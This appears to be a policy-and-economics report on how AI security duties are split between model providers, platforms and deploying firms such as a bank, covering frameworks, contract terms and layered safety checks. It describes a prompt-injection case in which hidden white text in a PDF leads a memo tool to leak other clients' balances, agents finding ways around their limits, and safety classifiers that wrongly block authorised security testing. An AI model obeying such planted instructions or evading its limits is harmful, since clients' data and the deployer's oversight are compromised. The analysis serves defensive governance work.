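The frameworks build on the shared responsibility model from cloud computing. Microsoft explains that a company is responsible for everything in its own data center, and that some of those responsibilities pass to Microsoft when the company moves to the cloud. WWT's *Partner POV DSPM and the AI Shared Responsibility Model* gives the usual summary, which is that the supplier handles security *of* the cloud and the customer handles security *in* the cloud. If a bank keeps client files on Amazon's servers, Amazon guards the building and keeps its customers' data separate, and the bank decides who may open the files.

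How much the supplier secures depends on what the customer buys:

- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS):** the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS):** the customer builds applications with tools that the supplier runs. Amazon Bedrock is an example.
- **Software as a service (SaaS):** the customer uses a finished application, such as ChatGPT Enterprise.

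This division works because investigators can usually tell afterwards whose part failed. If the bank left a folder of client files open to the public, the folder's settings would show it.

*The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, published by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, recommends the cloud model as a blueprint for AI. The cloud model works well for machines and accounts, but less well for an AI model's behavior. Suppose the bank's memo tool writes that a client has never missed a payment, when the file shows two missed. Anthropic's training, the bank's instructions to the model, the layout of the file and the analyst's wording may all have contributed, and changing any one of them might have prevented the error. A storage company can promise to return a file unchanged, but Anthropic can't specify in advance what a correct memo about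 every client would contain.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

CoSAI approved its framework on May 26, 2026. It divides an AI system into five layers:

1. **Business and usage:** the organization's policies, staff training and industry rules.
2. **Information:** the data that people and agents put into the system, and who may see it.
3. **Application:** the program around the model, including its tools and agents.
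4. **Platform:** the services and machines that run the model.
5. **Model provider:** the model's training, testing and documentation.

CoSAI's main rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The accountable party answers for the result and the responsible party does the work, and they can be different. For staff training, CoSAI makes the application developer responsible and the organization using the system accountable. For content filtering, it makes the customer's organization responsible and the model provider accountable.

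#### Who answers for each part of a prompt

What the model reads includes much more than the analyst's question. CoSAI lists who is accountable for each part under the three types of service:

| Part of the prompt | IaaS: the bank runs a model on rented machines | PaaS: the bank builds on a managed platform | SaaS: the bank uses a finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types or pastes | Customer | Customer | Customer |
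| Standing instructions to the model | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Documents the system retrieves | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for an agent's planning, tool calls and multi-step work | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The first row is clear. If the analyst pastes in the wrong client file, the bank answers for it whichever service it uses.

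The row on retrieved documents is less satisfactory, which matters because these documents are a common route for hidden instructions. For a managed platform, CoSAI marks the row "shared", which breaks its own rule. For a finished application, the table makes the application developer accountable, so if Claude searches the bank's document store from an enterprise account, Anthropic would be accountable for documents the bank wrote. CoSAI may mean that Anthropic is accountable for how the application handles the documents and the bank for their contents, but the table doesn't separate the two.

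CoSAI's summary matrix has a similar problem. For a customer running its own model on rented machines, it marks the application layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines "customer-owned" to mean that the customer has full accountability, and "provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer.

#### One prompt injection, four accountable parties

CoSAI tests the framework on its example of the tricked customer-service chatbot. At the bank, a borrower might send a PDF with a line of white text telling the model to add other clients' balances to the memo. The in-house memo tool reads the PDF and obeys. CoSAI would divide the accountability like this:

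- The model provider answers for how easily the model falls for such instructions, and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud company answers for keeping its tenants apart, which limits how far the damage can spread.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs and for controls that should have kept the tool away from other clients' records.
- The organization using the tool answers for classifying its data, deciding what the tool may reach and having a plan for incidents.

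The bank holds the last two roles because it built the memo tool. If it used an enterprise account instead, Anthropic would be both the model provider and the application developer. The framework is useful here because it gives each party something to fix, even while they argue about blame. It doesn't specify how to divide the cost among the four roles, or whether the model's weakness matters more than the bank's decision to give a memo tool access to every client.

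#### Agents that work with less supervision

CoSAI also ranks agents by autonomy, from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where people review its work only afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user or organization is accountable for every action because a person starts each one. At levels 2 and 3, accountability moves toward the application developer, who must build the approval steps and limits. At levels 4 and 5, the company supplying the agent platform shares accountability with the developer, and the customer is still responsible for setting the agent's boundaries and the rules for stopping it.

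This shift makes sense because a customer who no longer approves each step has less chance to catch a bad one. But it leaves two parties accountable for the most autonomous agents, where a single point of contact would be most useful. CoSAI suggests a contract in which the agent supplier accepts accountability at level 5.

#### Shadow AI, and what CoSAI leaves out

CoSAI lists shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, among the problems its framework should solve. If nobody is assigned to find these tools, nobody monitors them or is responsible for the risk of a leak. The framework makes the customer's organization accountable for detection and lists the AI service provider as "not involved". That understates what providers can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI already help employers block personal accounts on company networks.

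A related row, on the governance of data in outside AI tools, is harder to defend. CoSAI makes the AI service provider accountable and the customer's organization responsible. A bank has its own duties to its clients, but it could read this row as making OpenAI accountable for a client file that an analyst pasted into a personal ChatGPT account.

CoSAI leaves the consequences of failing a duty, including liability, enforcement and repairs, to law, contracts and company policy. It covers only security, and its stated scope excludes safety, consumer privacy and hallucinations, although several of its tables mention model safety. A loan figure invented by an AI therefore falls outside that scope.

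### Microsoft and the Berkeley profile

Microsoft divides AI responsibilities into three layers: the AI platform, the application and its use. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, though a provider may let customers configure some controls. Microsoft also says that users strongly influence what a generative system produces, so employers need to update their usage policies and train staff.

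Microsoft advises organizations to start with ready-made products such as Copilot and build their own only when those don't meet a need. Microsoft sells these products, but the advice is sensible for an employer without its own AI engineers. A ready-made product would reduce the bank's work because Microsoft takes on operational responsibility for the whole Copilot application, including the model, its plugins and its safety systems. Operational responsibility means running these systems and doesn't include a promise to pay when they fail. On Azure, Microsoft shares responsibility with the customer for design, tuning and integration. According to CoSAI, Amazon had not published a comparable shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026, so a bank using Bedrock has to work out more of the split itself.

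*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of California, Berkeley, is mainly for model developers and complements the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It bases responsibility on who is able to act, rather than assigning each component to a role. Under the profile, an organization should take on a task if it has the information and ability to act on it, could develop that ability, or is much better placed than others in the supply chain.

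Counting the abilities an organization could develop stops it from escaping a duty by choosing not to look. A provider that could build a detector for stolen accounts would have a reason to build one. The division of duties can also change over time. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, the bank can hold the stored prompts itself, so it is responsible for more of the investigation.

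The Berkeley principle can give several organizations the same duty. That is safer than giving it to nobody, but each organization may assume that another is acting. CoSAI's rule is easier to audit because an employer can check whether someone is named as responsible for every component.

### What the contracts say

#### Supervising users and checking answers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to business customers, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy, and the customer must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how it uses the service. If a thief uses the customer's access key, Anthropic can treat the traffic as the customer's. The customer must tell Anthropic promptly if it thinks someone has broken into its account.

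The customer must also judge whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it before it is used. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise accurate answers. The bank must warn its own users to check factual claims, so under the contract the bank is responsible for checking the loan figures in the credit memo.

OpenAI divides these duties in much the same way. The May 2025 version of its services agreement makes customers responsible for everything their users do, including people who reach the model through an application the customer built. Customers may not bypass safety measures and are solely responsible for how they use the answers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, customers of its financial services product remain responsible for decisions they make with it.

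OpenAI also expects employers to get any staff consent needed for administrators to read employees' content. In Europe, where an employee's consent is rarely valid, the bank would have to satisfy the privacy rules another way.

#### Agents

OpenAI's terms have a separate section on agents, including its personal agents, called dots. The user decides what access and instructions to give agents and is responsible for what they do. The user must also supervise them as the task requires, including by reviewing their actions. OpenAI can cite this section if an agent sends a client's balance to the wrong person.

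Google Cloud made similar changes in October 2026, extending its use restrictions to AI agents and changing its indemnification clause to include breaches involving them, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

Microsoft's description of Agent 365, its product for managing agents, also makes the customer responsible for the results of actions an agent takes under human authority. The customer sets the agent's limits, and Microsoft supplies monitoring, policy controls and audit records. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, calls this division reasonable but warns customers not to treat it as settled. Microsoft argues that as agents become more autonomous, security depends less on the model alone and more on how people assemble and limit the agent. That supports giving more duties to whoever builds the agent, who is not the customer if the agent is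 ready-made.

#### Indemnities: mostly for copyright

Anthropic's terms include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost of a claim that someone else brings. Anthropic defends customers if a third party alleges that their paid use of the service, the answers it produced, or the data Anthropic used for training infringes intellectual property. If a publisher claims that a passage in the credit memo copied its research, Anthropic may have to defend the bank and pay any damages.

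Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's prompts or data, the customer's changes to the answer, or the combination of the answer with other technology or content. An analyst who edits the memo and adds a chart from another supplier could therefore lose some of the protection.

OpenAI's indemnities don't cover cases in which the customer or its users disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features. They also don't cover beta or preview services, and OpenAI doesn't warrant that content in those services will be secure. These limits on previews seem to apply to Private Safety Processing while it is still a preview.

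Google Cloud promises to cover claims about its training data and the content its models generate, provided the customer follows responsible AI practices. Contract wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* limits this promise to services that are on Google's list and that the customer pays for without using credits or a free tier. For its main developer interface, Google Cloud lists its own models, such as Gemini and Veo, so a bank that uses Claude through Google Cloud should check whether anyone has promised to cover it.

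Personal accounts generally lack these indemnities. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that providers generally don't extend them to users of free versions.

Customers make promises in return, and some are wider than the providers' own. Anthropic's business customers must defend it against third-party claims related to their prompts and data, or to use that breaks its usage policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement adds claims related to applications the customer built. Google's terms for US government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, require the customer to cover claims arising from a user's breach of Google's use policy, where the law allows.

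If the analyst uploads a client file without permission and the client sues Anthropic, the bank would normally have to pay for Anthropic's defense. The bank would not have to pay to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or the law, for example if Anthropic had failed to keep the file confidential.

#### Liability caps

Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost business. The limits do not apply to the indemnities.

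If the bank pays Anthropic $600,000 a year and a breach costs it $4.99 million, the average in IBM's 2026 study, the cap would leave the bank to cover at least $4.39 million. To recover the $600,000, the bank would have to show that Anthropic was liable for at least that much in direct losses. But if the client sued Anthropic over the bank's data, the bank's promise to cover the claim would have no cap.

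OpenAI's 2025 agreement also has a 12-month liability cap, with exceptions for gross negligence, willful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees. The customer could also claim indirect losses for a breach of OpenAI's security commitments, but the cap would still apply to the total if the breach came from ordinary carelessness. According to ConductAtlas, the version dated January 1, 2026 keeps the 12-month cap.

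These are standard terms. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, but a small law firm probably can't.

#### Suspension

Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking the usage policy, or that the service is under attack. It can also suspend a customer for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct, such as a material rise in the cost of providing the service. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. If one analyst's misuse led Anthropic to suspend the whole account, the bank could lose its memo tool without compensation.

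Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend an individual user, and can suspend the user itself if the customer does not do so promptly. OpenAI can still suspend the entire service for a violation or a security emergency, without notice if necessary, but must try to keep an emergency suspension narrow.

### The two divisions side by side

| What happens | Who is accountable under CoSAI's framework | What the standard contracts say |
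|---|---|---|
| An analyst pastes the wrong file into an approved account | Customer | The customer answers for its prompts |
| A retrieved document contains hidden instructions and the model obeys | Several parties, including the model provider for the model's weakness | The customer answers for data it supplied; the provider does not warrant the answers |
| A thief uses the customer's access key | Customer, for managing access | The customer answers for activity under its account |
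| A highly autonomous agent does something harmful | Agent platform provider and application developer; the customer for the limits it set | OpenAI makes the user responsible for the agent's actions |
| An answer copies protected text | Model provider, for checking the licensing of its training data | The provider pays, with exclusions |

The frameworks and contracts agree on who is responsible for stolen keys and wrong files, and largely agree on copyright. They differ most on the model's behavior. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for making the model resistant to hidden instructions, but the standard contracts give the customer little recourse if it isn't. As agents become more autonomous, CoSAI moves accountability toward suppliers, while OpenAI keeps it with the user.

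Some of the difference is reasonable. A provider that charges a few cents per request can't insure every decision a customer bases on the answer, and it doesn't know whether the request concerns a loan or something minor. But the customer can't retrain the model, and at least under the contract, the liability cap gives the provider little financial reason to prevent losses much larger than the customer's fees.

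A bank can't rely on CoSAI's table to close this gap. Under Anthropic's terms, the entire agreement consists of the terms and the documents they incorporate, which don't include CoSAI's framework. CoSAI advises customers to put the division of duties into their vendor contracts. The bank could ask for a duty to report newly found weaknesses, a higher liability cap for failures on the provider's side, and the documents CoSAI recommends requesting, such as attack test results.

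### Is one accountable party per component enough?

Outsiders usually hold the deployer responsible for the result. The client gave the file to the bank, not to Anthropic, and European data protection law makes the bank responsible for it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also leaves a bank fully responsible for its regulatory duties when it buys technology from a supplier. CoSAI's own paper cites an airline that had to pay a customer because its chatbot gave a wrong answer. The bank's board will likewise want one executive to be responsible for the memo tool, rather than have responsibility divided across five layers.

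CoSAI's rule can still work despite this objection if the bank uses it only to decide who must build and repair each safeguard. The bank would be responsible to its client for the whole memo tool, and Anthropic would be responsible to the bank for the model's resistance to hidden instructions. But Anthropic's duty is worth much less to the bank if the contract provides no remedy, and managers may wrongly assume that naming a supplier in the table protects the bank from a regulator.

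CoSAI's rule of one party per activity, meant "to prevent overlaps", could also discourage useful duplication. Both the bank and the provider should look for stolen access keys, because each can notice signs that the other misses. It would be better to require both to look and name one to lead the response.

Technology companies also played a large part in writing the framework. Its contributors include staff from Intel, Meta and Cisco, and its reviewers include people from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell. The two chairs of CoSAI's technical steering committee come from Anthropic and IBM. None of the listed affiliations is a bank, hospital or union, though several contributors list no employer.

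CoSAI's framework doesn't seem to favor model providers. It makes them responsible for model safety, content filtering and resistance to prompt injection, which is more than Anthropic or OpenAI accepts in its standard terms. But a company risks little by accepting a duty in a voluntary framework that attaches no consequences to failure. CoSAI's members would show stronger commitment by writing the same duties into their standard contracts, with a remedy for customers when a provider fails to meet them.

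## Who is best placed to prevent each kind of harm?

CoSAI's framework reflects what its members could agree on, and the standard contracts reflect the providers' bargaining power. Economists who study accidents look instead for the division of duties that minimizes the total cost of harm and precautions. By that standard, the bank should lead in preventing some harms and the model provider in preventing others.

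### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that courts spend less effort on finding fault and put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he aimed to minimize three kinds of cost: accidents and their prevention, spreading losses, and running the legal system.

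It isn't always clear which party can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests that the law should then put the cost of the harm on the party that, if this turns out to be the wrong choice, can most easily get the other to prevent the harm, for example by paying them to do so.

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) describes a loss of 100 that the injurer can prevent by spending 10, or the victim by spending 20. Only the injurer should act, because a second precaution would be wasted. Shavell warns that this example can mislead because it assumes that either party can eliminate the risk alone. More often, each can only reduce it. In another of his examples, the expected loss is 15 if nobody takes care. The total cost, including precautions, is 14 if only the victim takes care, 13 if only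 the injurer does, and 11 if both do.

Shavell's model has one injurer and one victim, which fits a case where an AI system damages the bank's own records. If a client is harmed instead, the bank and the provider are both possible injurers. The cheapest set of precautions is the same in both cases, but the two companies have less reason to take them when a client is harmed, because the loss falls on someone else.

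### A worked example

In an invented example, a failure in the bank's memo tool would cause $1 million of harm and has a 10% chance of happening this year. The provider could spend $30,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance to 4%. The bank could spend $10,000 on a precaution that cuts it to 3%. If both act, the chance falls to 1%.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Total expected cost if the harm is $1 million | Total expected cost if the harm is $10 million |
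|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Provider only | $30,000 | 4% | $70,000 | $430,000 |
| Bank only | $10,000 | 3% | $40,000 | $310,000 |
| Both | $40,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $140,000 |

For the smaller harm, only the bank should act. Once it has, the provider's precaution would cost $30,000 and lower the chance of harm by only two more percentage points, which is worth $20,000. For the larger harm, those two points are worth $200,000, so both should act. The provider's precaution is worth more than it costs once the harm exceeds $1.5 million.

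The example also assumes that the provider's precaution protects only one customer, but many provider safeguards protect all of them. For instance, a provider can train a model once to resist hidden instructions, and every customer benefits. If the $30,000 protected two such banks, it would save $40,000 and be worth spending even for the smaller harm.

### Why each party may do too little

#### When the provider doesn't pay for the whole harm

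Now suppose a liability cap leaves the provider bearing a tenth of the $10 million harm. If the bank has already acted, the provider's precaution reduces its expected loss by $20,000 (2% of $1 million) but still costs $30,000, so the provider has no financial reason to act. Without that precaution, the total expected cost is $310,000 instead of $140,000.

Shavell's *liability for accidents* (2008) describes the same effect in companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. They take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. A cap has this effect even on a rich company, because it limits what the company has to pay.

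Caps probably discourage safeguards for a single customer more than those that protect several. If the precaution protected two banks with capped contracts, it would save the provider $40,000, and the provider would take it. Investigating why one bank's tool keeps obeying instructions hidden in its documents is work for that bank alone, so a cap is more likely to discourage it.

#### When the parties share the loss

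Making both parties pay through joint liability may not solve the problem. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that people who share the result of their work have a reason to free ride. Border (2004) gives a proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. A team member will make the right effort only if they receive the full value of any extra output they produce. In a team of two, each would need 100% of the extra output, but their shares can add up to only 100%. So if nobody can observe how hard each one worked, no way of dividing the output gives both the right incentive.

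The same arithmetic applies to a shared loss. Suppose the harm in the example is $2 million and the two companies split it equally. Both should act, because the total expected cost is then $60,000, compared with $70,000 if only the bank acts. But the provider's precaution would reduce its own share of the expected loss by only $20,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so it would leave the work to the bank.

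One solution is to make the two companies' combined payments larger than the harm, for example by adding a fine that goes to the state. Another is to find out what each company did, because Holmstrom's problem depends on effort being hidden. Logs that show whose safeguard failed therefore improve incentives as well as helping investigators.

Courts can use such evidence under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell shows that in theory this leads both injurer and victim to take the right amount of care. The injurer wants to avoid liability, and the victim bears the loss if the injurer was careful enough. However, the court has to know how much care was right, and it can enforce only what it can check. It could easily tell whether the bank had a scanner, but it would struggle to judge whether the bank had set it up well.

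#### When neither knows the other's costs

In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) study accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither knows what prevention would cost the other. Each party's care protects both from liability, so each is tempted to leave precautions to the other. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety". They favor fines for skipping a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows, though they acknowledge that their analysis assumes an ideal regulator. Another remedy is to let the party that took care recover the cost from the other.

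Their model concerns strangers who cannot negotiate, whereas the bank and its provider have a contract. If the bank bears the other $9 million in the example with the cap, the provider's precaution would save the bank $180,000. The bank could pay the provider $15,000 to take that precaution, and both would be better off. But the bank would need a way to check that the provider had done the work, and a small customer on standard terms may be unable to make such an offer.

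### Four kinds of harm

Barrett and colleagues would give a task to the organization with the information and ability to do it. Under the economic theory, the organization also needs a reason to do it well.

#### Leaked confidential data

The bank should take the lead in preventing leaks that start with its own staff, since only the bank knows who may see each file. It can scan prompts or limit access.

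Many leaks are never discovered, which weakens the bank's incentive to prevent them. If people traced only one leak in ten back to the bank, the $10,000 precaution in the $1 million example would reduce the bank's expected costs by only $7,000, so the bank might not take it. Shavell's remedy is to raise the damages in proportion, here to ten times the harm. Another option is rules that require precautions in advance, which don't depend on anyone discovering the leak.

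The provider should take the lead in protecting copies on its servers. The bank can't repair a flaw there and can only send less data or insist that the provider keep less. Personal accounts are harder, because the bank has little control over them and the provider has little commercial reason to look for workers who should be using a different account.

#### Help with dangerous misuse

If someone uses a model to plan a cyberattack, the provider is usually best placed to notice because it can compare activity across accounts. The employer should act too, because the harm can be very large, as in the $10 million column. It can protect access keys, keep track of who is using them and answer alerts at fairly low cost.

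The provider and the deploying organization both have weak incentives to prevent misuse because the victim is usually someone else. A bank loses little directly if an employee uses its AI account to attack another company, unless the law makes the bank pay or the story becomes public. The provider risks its reputation, but strict filters annoy paying customers. Customers should not be able to switch off the provider's safeguards against the most serious misuse, since they may be the ones misusing the model.

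#### Prompt injection

CoSAI divides accountability for prompt injection among several parties, but the organization that deploys the model can sometimes do the most to limit the harm. Suppose a bank's memo tool can read 10,000 client records, and its model follows the instructions in one malicious PDF in 100, exposing all the records when it does. Each malicious PDF then exposes 100 records on average. If the provider halves the model's failure rate, the average falls to 50. If the bank's developers instead let the tool read only the record of the client in the memo, the average falls to 0.01.

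The bank should therefore limit access first, which requires no expertise in training models. But some tasks require broad access. A tool that searches all loans for late payments needs all the records, so for that task the bank depends much more on the provider's training.

The provider also has information the bank needs, because it can test the model against known attacks, while the bank may never have seen one. Without a failure rate from those tests, the bank has to guess how much access is safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers test for weaknesses and report them to the companies that build on their models, while keeping details that would help attackers out of public documents.

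Under the standard contracts, the bank bears most of the loss if an attack succeeds, so it has a strong incentive to limit access. The provider's incentive to improve the model comes more from competition, and customers can compare how well models resist attacks only if someone publishes test results.

#### An agent that exceeds its authority

The deployer decides what an agent may do, so it has to state the limits clearly. If an analyst at a bank tells an agent to "clean up the client database" and it deletes 300 old accounts, people could disagree about whether it exceeded its authority. The bank can also give the agent its own login with few permissions and require a person to approve deletions and payments.

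Those limits fail if the agent finds a way around them. The deployer cannot train a model not to do this, but the provider can, and the provider can also test for it before release. The provider should therefore be mainly responsible for preventing agents from evading limits, and the deployer for setting them. If another company supplies the agent platform, that company should make sure approvals and the stop button work.

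The bank has a good reason to protect its own database, but less reason to keep an agent out of another company's systems. It may also run too many agents, even if it supervises each one well. Similarly, Shavell argues that under negligence rules, people who take proper care do too much of a risky activity because they don't pay for the accidents that still happen. In his example, they do it three times when twice would be best.

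### What scholars and practitioners propose

A roundtable in Singapore discussed how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. It took place in October 2023 with funding from Google's charitable arm, according to AI Singapore's *AI Governance Roundtable*. The discussion predates today's workplace agents, but most of its proposals still apply.

Norhashim's report in *AI Governance Roundtable #1* recommends that developers control the quality of their training data, explain what their models can and cannot do, and plan for service failures. It recommends that deployers manage the risks specific to their industry, test models against the industry's standards, and teach users their responsibilities. It also says the two should look for duties that neither has taken on and assign them by contract. Roundtable participants asked whether developers should have a duty to keep monitoring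 how customers use their systems, since developers are often best placed to fix a fault that affects everyone.

The participants compared developers to companies that sell raw materials, which have limited responsibility for what customers make from them, and to companies that design components, which have more responsibility, especially if only they know a component's flaws. The component comparison fits Anthropic and OpenAI better, because they make many design choices that customers cannot inspect. The participants also compared developers to universities, which don't answer for what their graduates do. That comparison may suit a model that anyone can download and change, but it fits a hosted model poorly, because the provider still runs the model and can alter or withdraw it.

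#### Can small deployers test a model?

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) argues that deployers need to test their own applications because a model's behavior depends on what they build around it. It cites research in which adding document search made models less safe and training on harmless data weakened their safeguards. A provider's tests of the model alone therefore can't establish how the bank's memo tool will behave.

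A team at GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots. It wrote or collected 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. The chatbots' results differed notably because of how their developers had set them up and what they were for.

A two-person IT department could not easily repeat this testing, because someone has to choose prompts that suit the business and check that the software grades the answers correctly. Free tools can run the tests, which use only prompts and replies and don't require access to the model's inner workings. GovTech is building a central testing platform for its own teams, and a trade association could do the same for small law firms. The pilot covered only chatbots, so a firm that uses agents would need further tests.

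Goh and colleagues warn that asking deployers to test may shift work away from model developers, and say that deployers' tests should add to the developers' own. This matters most for small customers. It makes little sense for a thousand law firms each to pay to test the same model for the same weakness.

#### Can providers act without knowing the context?

Providers don't know who may see a client file or whether a security test is authorized, which is a good reason not to hold them responsible for every leak. They have less of an excuse for misuse and unsafe agents, because much of the relevant behavior is visible in the requests they receive. The deployer can also give the provider some of the missing facts, such as a list of systems its security team may test, without sharing any client data.

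The roundtable also noted that when regulations don't specify who must do what, deployers may demand more information than they need from developers. A standard set of documents covering known weaknesses and test results would help more than a separate questionnaire from every deployer.

#### Who speaks for the people outside the contract?

The bank and the provider can agree on a division of duties that suits them both but leaves the bank's client badly protected. Neither the client nor the company that an agent attacks has any part in the negotiation.

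Market pressure makes products safer only to a limited extent. Shavell notes that customers who know a product's risks pay less for a dangerous one, which gives its maker a reason to improve it even without liability. The roundtable's participants doubted that customers could choose models this way, since models may not differ enough in how responsibly developers build them, and many contracts are "take it or leave it". Even a well-informed bank would mostly consider its own losses rather than harm to others.

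Insurance could pay victims, but participants worried that it might make companies less careful. In Shavell's analysis, this depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions a company takes. An insurer that can see them can charge careful companies less. Otherwise, the policy will usually leave the company with part of the loss.

Regulation can protect outsiders more directly by requiring precautions before anyone is hurt. The roundtable's report favors risk-based rules for particular industries over broad rules for the technology. Industry rules suit confidentiality, because a bank and a hospital have different duties, but they are less suited to misuse, because both use the same model with the same classifiers.

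#### What if nobody knows the costs?

The answer can change with the figures. In the $1 million example, only the bank should act because the provider's precaution costs $30,000. If that precaution cost $15,000, both should act, because the total would be $35,000 rather than the $40,000 with the bank acting alone. Real companies don't have figures this precise, and providers haven't published how many attacks their monitoring catches.

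For such cases, Calabresi and Melamed advise putting the cost on the party that can most easily get the other to act. That is often the provider, because it can change a default setting or a contract term for thousands of customers at once. But if the provider had to cover every loss in full, its customers would have little reason to be careful. Shavell finds the same problem when injurers must always compensate careless victims. A compromise would make the provider pay a larger share of the harm when its own safeguards fail, and leave the customer with the losses from permissions and files that only the customer controls. In the $10 million example, raising the provider's share from 10% to just over 15% would be enough to make its precaution worth the money.

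## What happens when the provider's checks and the employer's checks disagree?

Even if the bank and the model provider agree on who leads on each kind of harm, both will still check many of the same requests, and sometimes only one will object. Today either can usually stop a request without the other's consent. How much safety this adds, and how much ordinary work it stops, depends on how often each check is wrong and whether both are wrong about the same requests.

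### What two checks catch together

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank sends 100,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful. The provider's check catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The bank's check catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the average results are:

| Rule | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests stopped |
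|---|---|---|
| Provider's check alone | 2 | About 100 |
| Bank's check alone | 4 | About 1,000 |
| Either may block | 0.4 | About 1,100 |
| Both must agree to block | 5.6 | About 1 |

If either check can block a request, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, so an average of 0.4 of the 20 harmful requests get through (20 × 0.1 × 0.2). If both checks must agree to block a request, they stop 72% of the harmful ones (0.9 × 0.8), and an average of 5.6 of the 20 get through.

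Letting the bank block requests too stops 1.6 more harmful requests than the provider's check alone, but also about 1,000 more harmless ones. That may be worth it if the harmful requests are attacks on a payment system, but not if they are minor breaches of company policy.

The result is worse if the two checks tend to miss the same requests. Suppose the bank's check still misses 20% of harmful requests overall, but 80% of those the provider's check misses. Then 1.6 harmful requests pass when either check can block a request, four times as many as before. The bank's check now stops only 0.4 harmful requests that the provider's check misses, with the same 1,000 false alarms.

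### Do safety checks make the same mistakes?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of safety checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safe system should block. The checks were a set of 174 fixed text rules and four language models acting as judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The rules combined with one judge missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

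Making one check more accurate doesn't always make the combination of checks safer. When Yang added a rule pack for cloud systems, the rules on their own missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but the pack caught none of the ones that a group of three judges had let through.

The study found no sign that the rules and the judges made the same mistakes, but it could not establish that their errors were independent. It also did not include an attacker who adapts to the checks. The rules missed 52.9% of one group of actions they were not written for, so a check that differs from the others can still perform poorly.

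Research on language models in general also finds shared errors. In one set of test results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) combined medical models in groups of three and found that all three agreed on many of the groups' high-risk errors.

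Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a provider's real classifiers with an employer's real scanner. The research suggests that a second language model looking for the same misuse would help the bank less than a check that uses different information, such as a list of approved security tests or of each analyst's clients.

### The provider refuses work the employer authorized

Suppose the bank's security engineer asks Claude to test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the bank's login page. The bank has approved the test, but Anthropic's classifier has no access to the approval and may block the request. The bank cannot switch the classifier off, so Anthropic's check prevails.

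The bank can ask for an exception. In July 2026, Anthropic divided the blocked cyber activities into two groups. Prohibited uses stay blocked, and an approval notice reproduced by Fintable (2026) gives ransomware development and mass data theft as examples. Verified security professionals can apply for fewer blocks on "dual use" activities, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable, because these have legitimate defensive purposes.

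Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the bank applies once, and its administrator then gives access to particular staff. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. It has three levels of access, with stricter security requirements at the higher ones. It may turn down organizations whose identity it can't confirm or whose main business isn't defensive, and it can later narrow or withdraw access.

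Approval can come much faster. A security researcher at AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. But according to the notice Fintable reproduced, the classifiers may still block approved users' legitimate work.

Hiring an outside company to test the bank's systems may require further permission. That company's approval covers work on its own code and systems, so the company has to apply separately to use the model on a client's systems. The bank and the testing company could therefore agree on every detail of a test and still be unable to use Claude for it.

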